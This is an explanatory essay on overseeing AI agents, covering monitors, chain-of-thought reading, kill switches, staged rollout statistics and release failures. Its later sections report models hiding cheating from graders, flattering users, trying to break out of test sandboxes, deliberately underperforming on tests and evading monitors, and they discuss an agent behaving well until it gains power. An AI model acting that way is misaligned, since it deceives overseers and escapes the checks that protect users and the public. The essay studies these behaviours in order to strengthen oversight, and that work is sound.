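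A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. For eleven months, a wrong setting disabled the filters that should have blocked dangerous biological content in conversations with Anthropic's outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. The absence of alarms during those months was therefore not evidence that the conversations were safe. ai.rud.is reports that a later search found no evidence of worrying misuse.

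The invented company would notice such a failure quickly, because its monitor normally raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and a sudden silence would be suspicious. A partial failure is harder to spot, but the company can check for one by regularly planting simulated dangerous runs and measuring how many reach a reviewer, and how quickly. If 80 out of 100 do, the true share of dangerous runs that reach a reviewer is probably between 71% and 87%. This estimate holds only if the simulated runs resemble real ones, and the models involved may recognise them as tests.

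### Reading the model's written reasoning

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions often sees them too late or cannot tell what they mean. An order to pay a new supplier $40,000 looks the same whether or not the supplier is genuine. The agent's chain of thought may show that it failed to find the supplier's address and decided to pay anyway. A monitor that reads that reasoning can raise the alarm before the order goes out.

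OpenAI's investigation gives some reason for optimism. The company's models sometimes tried to hide from an automated grader that they had cheated on a task, but their written reasoning was highly explicit about this.

However, a model does not have to write down everything that affects its actions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, without written reasoning, could solve half of the maths problems that take a person about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem five times. So a long, complicated scheme would probably leave traces in the text, but one that a person could plan in two minutes might not. The fraudulent payment may need no more thought than that, though results on maths problems are only a rough guide to planning.

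Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the objectionable part while still acting the same way. Because of this concern, Anthropic modified a new classifier for its training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. Anthropic also acknowledges that a future model might do much more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read, which would call the company's risk assessment into question.

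Honest reasoning can also be wrong. The letter from Casar's office quotes Anthropic's description of a test in which its model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real. The model wrongly concluded that they were simulated and went ahead. A monitor looking for bad intentions might have classified this reasoning as safe.

The company should therefore treat suspicious written reasoning as a good reason to raise an alarm, but it should not cancel an alarm that the agent's actions have set off just because the written reasoning looks innocent.

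### Automatic and human triggers

If the company lets its monitor suspend a flagged run immediately, stopping the run no longer depends on a person deciding in time. The second factor rises from 0.90 to nearly 1, and the chance of a successful stop rises from 71% to 79%. That increase is about twelve times what the company would get by making the switch ten times more reliable.

The drawback is about 1,000 needless suspensions a day. If each lasts 30 minutes, customers lose 500 hours a day in total, or less than two seconds per run averaged over a million runs. Some harmless runs may miss their deadlines, but that seems worth accepting to stop about 290 more dangerous runs a year.

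People are better than automatic triggers at judging unusual cases, but they have reasons to hesitate. IT Brew points out that it may be unclear whether the software's supplier or the customer's head of IT has the authority to stop an agent. An automatic trigger avoids an argument over authority during an emergency, but it does not remove the reluctance altogether, because the same people choose its threshold. If false alarms annoy them enough, they may raise the threshold until the monitor catches very little.

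OpenAI's rule that staff must pause when in doubt is a compromise. The company is also developing a way to end tests automatically when the people on call do not respond. As with the relay's "keep running" signal, silence leads to a stop. This removes the delay when someone is asleep or unsure, but it would not prevent a wrong decision like the one on 27 June, when staff did respond.

Automatic triggers work best where danger can be measured. Knight could have set a limit in dollars, and the invented company can set limits on payments, deleted records or letters per hour. Where danger can't be measured, a second model can check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI offers customers a system that does this and either blocks the action or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested from the July incident. Asking the user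 is the weaker option, because people get used to saying yes. Anthropic found that most of its employees had set its coding agent to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

The company could suspend single runs automatically and let staff release them after a check. For the whole service, it could use the number of alarms as a trigger. The monitor normally raises about 42 an hour, and if false alarms were independent and evenly spread over the day, 80 in one hour would almost never happen by chance. But an update that changed the style of the agent's letters could also cause 80 alarms, if it led the monitor to wrongly flag them all as fraud. At 80 alarms, the company could therefore page a named person, who would have 15 minutes to show that the alarms were false before the service shut down.

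## Widening use in stages

The company's monitor, staff and switch together fail to stop about 29% of dangerous runs. The resulting harm depends on how many dangerous runs there are, which nobody knows before launch. The company can find out at lower risk through staged deployment, which means giving a system more users or more powers in steps, and taking each step only if the last one went well.

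### What a small start buys

Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor will typically flag the first or second dangerous run, whether the agent does 10,000 runs a day or 1,000,000. If the company then needs a day to withdraw the agent, the agent will do about one more dangerous run at 10,000 runs a day. At 1,000,000 it will do about 100 more, and about 29 of them will go unstopped. Staff can also find the real alarm more easily at 10,000 runs a day, because the monitor raises about 10 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

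If nothing goes wrong in three days at 10,000 runs a day, the company will have 30,000 clean runs. By the rule of three, as many as one run in 10,000 could still be dangerous, which would mean up to 100 dangerous runs a day at full volume. To bring that upper limit down to one a day, the company would need 3,000,000 clean runs, which would take 300 days at this pace.

That calculation assumes the monitor detects every dangerous run. If it detects only 80%, the clean record limits the rate of detected dangerous runs, which is 0.8 times the true rate, so the company needs 3,000,000 / 0.8 = 3,750,000 runs, or 375 days.

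Increasing the volume in stages is quicker than holding it at one level. In this schedule, the company stays at each volume for 30 days, then multiplies it by ten.

| Runs a day | Clean runs by the end of the stage | Highest plausible rate of dangerous runs | Dangerous runs a day this allows at the next volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 330,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 0.9 |
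| 100,000 | 3,330,000 | 1 in 1,110,000 | 0.9 |

The company reaches full volume after 90 days, with slightly more evidence than it would have gathered in 300 days at 10,000 runs a day. The figure in the last column is roughly three times the growth factor, divided by the number of days in the stage. A company growing a hundredfold in one step would therefore need to wait 300 days for the same assurance. If the monitor detects 80% of dangerous runs, each 30-day stage should be extended to about 38 days.

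In the first stage, the company can also read every run and compare the results with the monitor's alarms to measure how much the monitor misses. If a person needs 10 minutes to read a run, reading all 1,000 takes 167 hours a day, about as long as the company expects to spend checking alarms at full volume.

Stages can also widen the agent's powers. The agent might at first draft letters for staff to send, then send them itself, and later make small payments to known suppliers. Running without problems is evidence only about the powers the agent had at the time, so a million letters sent without a problem is very little evidence about how it would handle payments. Before letting it make payments, the company could have the agent propose them for a month while staff decide whether to make them.

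The company should write down its criteria for moving to the next stage before the current one begins, since people who have promised customers a launch date will find reasons to call a doubtful result good. Besides a number of clean runs, the criteria could include the share of planted dangerous runs that reached a reviewer, and a drill in which staff withdraw the agent at the next stage's volume. The company also needs to be able to return to the previous version, and it loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights.

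### How far past safety supports future safety

The rule of three leaves out everything the company knew before the first run. Strigini (2025) gives an example of why that knowledge matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on one flight in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, nearly all of it because the model might be one of the bad ones.

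Safe operation quickly makes that possibility much less likely. A bad model has only a 0.7% chance of completing 500 flights without an accident. After 500 clean flights, the probability that the model is bad falls from 10% to about 0.07%, and the risk of an accident on the next flight falls to about one in 135,000. Early stages are useful mainly because they expose the worst systems while few people are using them.

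Real assessors rarely know that there are exactly two kinds of airliner. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before they see any results, and few could justify such a detailed opinion. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts of that opinion they can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method uses the most pessimistic result from all the sets of starting probabilities consistent with those parts.

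*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this method to growing fleets of self-driving vehicles. Some initial confidence justifies a little operation. If the vehicles operate safely, that justifies more operation, and so on. In the simplest version, the assessor supplies one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault.

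Suppose the company puts that probability at 92%, completes 30,000 clean runs, and wants to know whether the next 150,000 will also be clean. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and an extremely rare one will probably stay hidden for another 150,000 runs. The rate that gives the most pessimistic forecast lies in between, at about one in 81,000. A fault with that rate had a 69% chance of going unnoticed so far, so the probability that it exists has fallen only from 8% to 5.7%. If it does exist, it has an 84% chance of appearing in the next 150,000 runs.

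**Chance of trouble in the next stage = 0.057 × 0.84 ≈ 4.8%**

The company can therefore be 95% confident in a next stage five times as long as its whole past record. The table shows the initial confidence that Bishop and colleagues calculate for next stages of different lengths, and what each length means after 30,000 clean runs.

| Length of the next stage, compared with past operation | Initial confidence needed for 95% confidence in the next stage | Runs in the next stage |
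|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 7% | 1,200 |
| 0.2 times | 50% | 6,000 |
| Equal | 82% | 30,000 |
| 5 times | 92% | 150,000 |
| 100 times | 95% | 3,000,000 |

The last row shows that an assessor who wants 95% confidence in a stage 100 times as long as the record must have had about 95% confidence at the start, because the clean runs add almost nothing. They add a lot for shorter stages, which is the argument for taking many small steps.

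Fast growth uses up this assurance sooner. The 150,000 runs last 15 days at 10,000 a day but less than four hours at full volume. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator runs five vehicles for two years without an accident. With the same initial confidence of 92%, it can be 95% sure of another ten years without one if it keeps to those five vehicles. If it instead adds ten vehicles a month, that period falls to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the period from falling below about 15 months.

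The initial confidence is the hardest part to justify. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial probability of having no faults is plausible for very simple systems, but generally not for the control functions of self-driving vehicles, which depend on machine learning. Expensive checking doesn't guarantee that software is free of faults either. They note that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

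For complex systems they suggest starting with a weaker claim, that the failure rate is probably below some very small number. This works only while that number is too small to matter for the planned operation. Before launch, the company would need good reasons to believe that fewer than perhaps one run in 100 million is dangerous, and the earlier sections suggest that it has none. If it instead treats every failure rate as equally likely, the formula n / (n + m) gives only a 17% chance that the next 150,000 runs will be clean, compared with at least 95% for the same runs under the assumption of 92% confidence.

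The method suits the kill switch much better. If engineers have examined a small shutdown program and are 92% confident that it has no design fault, 300 drills without a failure support 95% confidence that it will work on all of the next 1,500 demands. At one demand a day, that covers about four years, provided that nobody changes the program. The figure excludes physical faults, such as a jammed relay, whose likelihood the company has to estimate from maintenance records.

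### When old evidence stops counting

Bishop and colleagues assume that the chance of failure stays the same from one run to the next, and that future runs resemble past ones. A new version of the model or a change to the switch breaks the first assumption. *Certified Control* (2021) makes this point about self-driving cars, where changing the code invalidates the statistics gathered before the change.

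Developers can carry over some evidence from an earlier version if they have good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. But even a slight doubt can greatly increase the testing required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that it meets a particular safety target. If the developer is certain that the next version is at least as safe, it needs no further road tests to show that this version meets the target. If the developer is only 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more miles.

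New users can break the second assumption without any change to the model. Employees and keen volunteers usually try a product first, and they do not behave like the general public. Bishop and colleagues give the example of driving only in summer, which is a poor basis for predictions about winter. The company could reduce this problem by choosing early customers at random, but it would still see few of the criminals who will look for weaknesses once the agent can move real money.

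Similar runs also add less evidence than they seem to, like repeated presses of the same button. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that when an assessor treats runs as independent, a long clean record can lead to the most optimistic conclusion their beliefs allow. If the runs may depend on one another, more clean runs can eventually lower the assessor's confidence, because a very long clean record can also come from a system that tends to repeat its last result and happened to start well. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this drop in confidence disappears if the system is simple enough that it may have no faults at all, which is another advantage of a simple switch.

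Under the method of Bishop and colleagues, a single accident removes all confidence in future operation, because it disproves the claim that the system has no faults. They consider this reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe system should have no accidents, but say the method is inadequate for large fleets, which will have some accidents even if they are safe enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work on carrying evidence across versions, which also relies on assumptions about how the change affected safety.

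### Three releases that went wrong

Google, the security company CrowdStrike and OpenAI have each published a timeline of a release they had to reverse.

| Release | When trouble appeared | Reversal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud policy change, 12 June 2025 | Almost immediately | Complete within 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes after the start |
| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | When machines loaded the update | After 78 minutes | About 99% of machines online ten days later |
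| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 24–25 April 2025 | Clear to OpenAI two days after the rollout | Began the next day | About 24 hours after the reversal began |

Google had released its new code region by region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google added a feature to the program that checks whether customers' requests are authorised and within their limits. The faulty part of the code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. On 12 June someone made such a change, and the new policy contained blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the program began to crash in every region.

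The staged rollout therefore provided no evidence about the faulty code, no matter how many requests the program handled in those two weeks. The data that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. Google has since promised to spread such data gradually, and to put changes to critical programs behind settings that engineers can turn on for a few projects at a time.

Google also had a kill switch, a "red button" that turned off the part of the program the new feature used. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The button was ready after about 25 minutes, and they finished applying it everywhere within 40. In some of the largest regions, so many copies of the program then restarted together that they overloaded a database they all needed, which delayed full recovery. Google's response would have met the invented company's 60-minute limit for stopping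 the fault, but customers in those regions waited much longer for a working service. The failure also took down the page where Google reports failures, so its first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the protection software on its customers' computers in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It did not do the same for the small data files that tell the software what to look for. A bug in an automatic check let through one such file, which crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

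CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test, the automatic check, and four earlier files of the same type that had worked. Four successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since promised to send updates to a small group of machines first, a practice known as canary deployment.

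Withdrawing the file protected machines that connected later, but some that were already repeatedly crashing and restarting stayed down for days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% were back by 24 July. A developer therefore has to test whether its rollback still works after the failure it is meant to reverse.

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that those users seemed to like it and that automatic tests of its behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for such sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

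The trial measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people, so a larger trial using the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI also believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that each seemed beneficial when tested separately. This is a reason to test, at every stage, the exact version that the next stage will use.

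By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week at the time, so a great many may have used the faulty version. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when its metrics look good.

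### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 developers were releasing a model's capabilities in stages, as well as adding users in stages. Anthropic, for example, diverted some requests to Fable 5 to a weaker model. OpenAI gave a more detailed account of how it released Astra, which it had restricted in August because it might be capable of hacking.

The staging began during training. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence that the models behaved as intended, and restarted it on 28 August.

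Astra then had to pass tests of its behaviour before OpenAI's staff could use it, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI restricted that use at first, then made Astra more widely available internally as a coding agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

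OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after announcing that decision. The advanced hacking functions went only to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI would not name. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the order of access to the general model as customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, then paying users. About a week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* listed it as available in ChatGPT Work, its Codex coding agent, and the interface that lets other companies build on the model.

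OpenAI therefore added users much faster than it expanded the model's powers. This order is sensible because one successful attack on a power grid could do more harm than many bad letters. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to all of Astra's external work with tools. The monitor can stop a task automatically, although in ChatGPT and Codex it may prompt the user to review the action instead.

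The published criteria define when a model needs stronger safeguards, but *Path to Astra* does not state how much trouble-free use justifies moving from one group of users to the next. Outsiders therefore have no number against which to check OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at half the rate, ten times as much use would produce five times as many incidents.

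### An agent that waits for more power

Staging works best if a faulty agent misbehaves at random, because some trouble then appears while the stakes are low. An agent with bad aims might behave well while it can be stopped, and act on those aims only once it has enough power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Clean runs can't distinguish a harmless agent from a waiting one, because both produce them. Suppose the company initially gives a 90% chance that its agent is harmless, 8% that it has an ordinary fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, and 2% that it is waiting. After 3,000,000 clean runs, the company can practically rule out the ordinary fault, which slightly raises the probability that the agent is waiting, to 2.2%.

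This problem can arise even if agents don't plot. An agent limited to payments of $100 is hardly worth a professional fraudster's time, but one that can pay $50,000 is. Attackers therefore wait, and the agent faces its hardest cases only after the company has widened its powers. Increasing the number of agents can also change their behaviour. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and worked together in July, which a first stage with a handful of agents might never have shown.

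Developers can test whether an agent is waiting for more power before it misbehaves by offering it a false opportunity, known as a honeypot. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Honeypot results are more relevant to widening use than a record of ordinary runs, because the agent seems to have the power that the next stage would give it.

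A honeypot works only if the agent mistakes it for a real situation. The system card reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, and that it was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. These results show what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI's other tests found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But a developer can no longer assume that a model waiting for a chance to misbehave would reveal this. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

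Small steps still help against an agent that misbehaves too early. If its powers grow gradually, it may act while it can do only limited damage, and the company then learns that it is untrustworthy. A patient agent would wait for the last step, so the company has to decide in advance which powers it will never grant on the basis of good behaviour. It could let the agent write more letters as its clean record grows, but permanently keep the $50,000 daily limit and the bank's delay on payments. Those limits cap the loss on the day the agent stops behaving well, even if that is after ten years without an incident.
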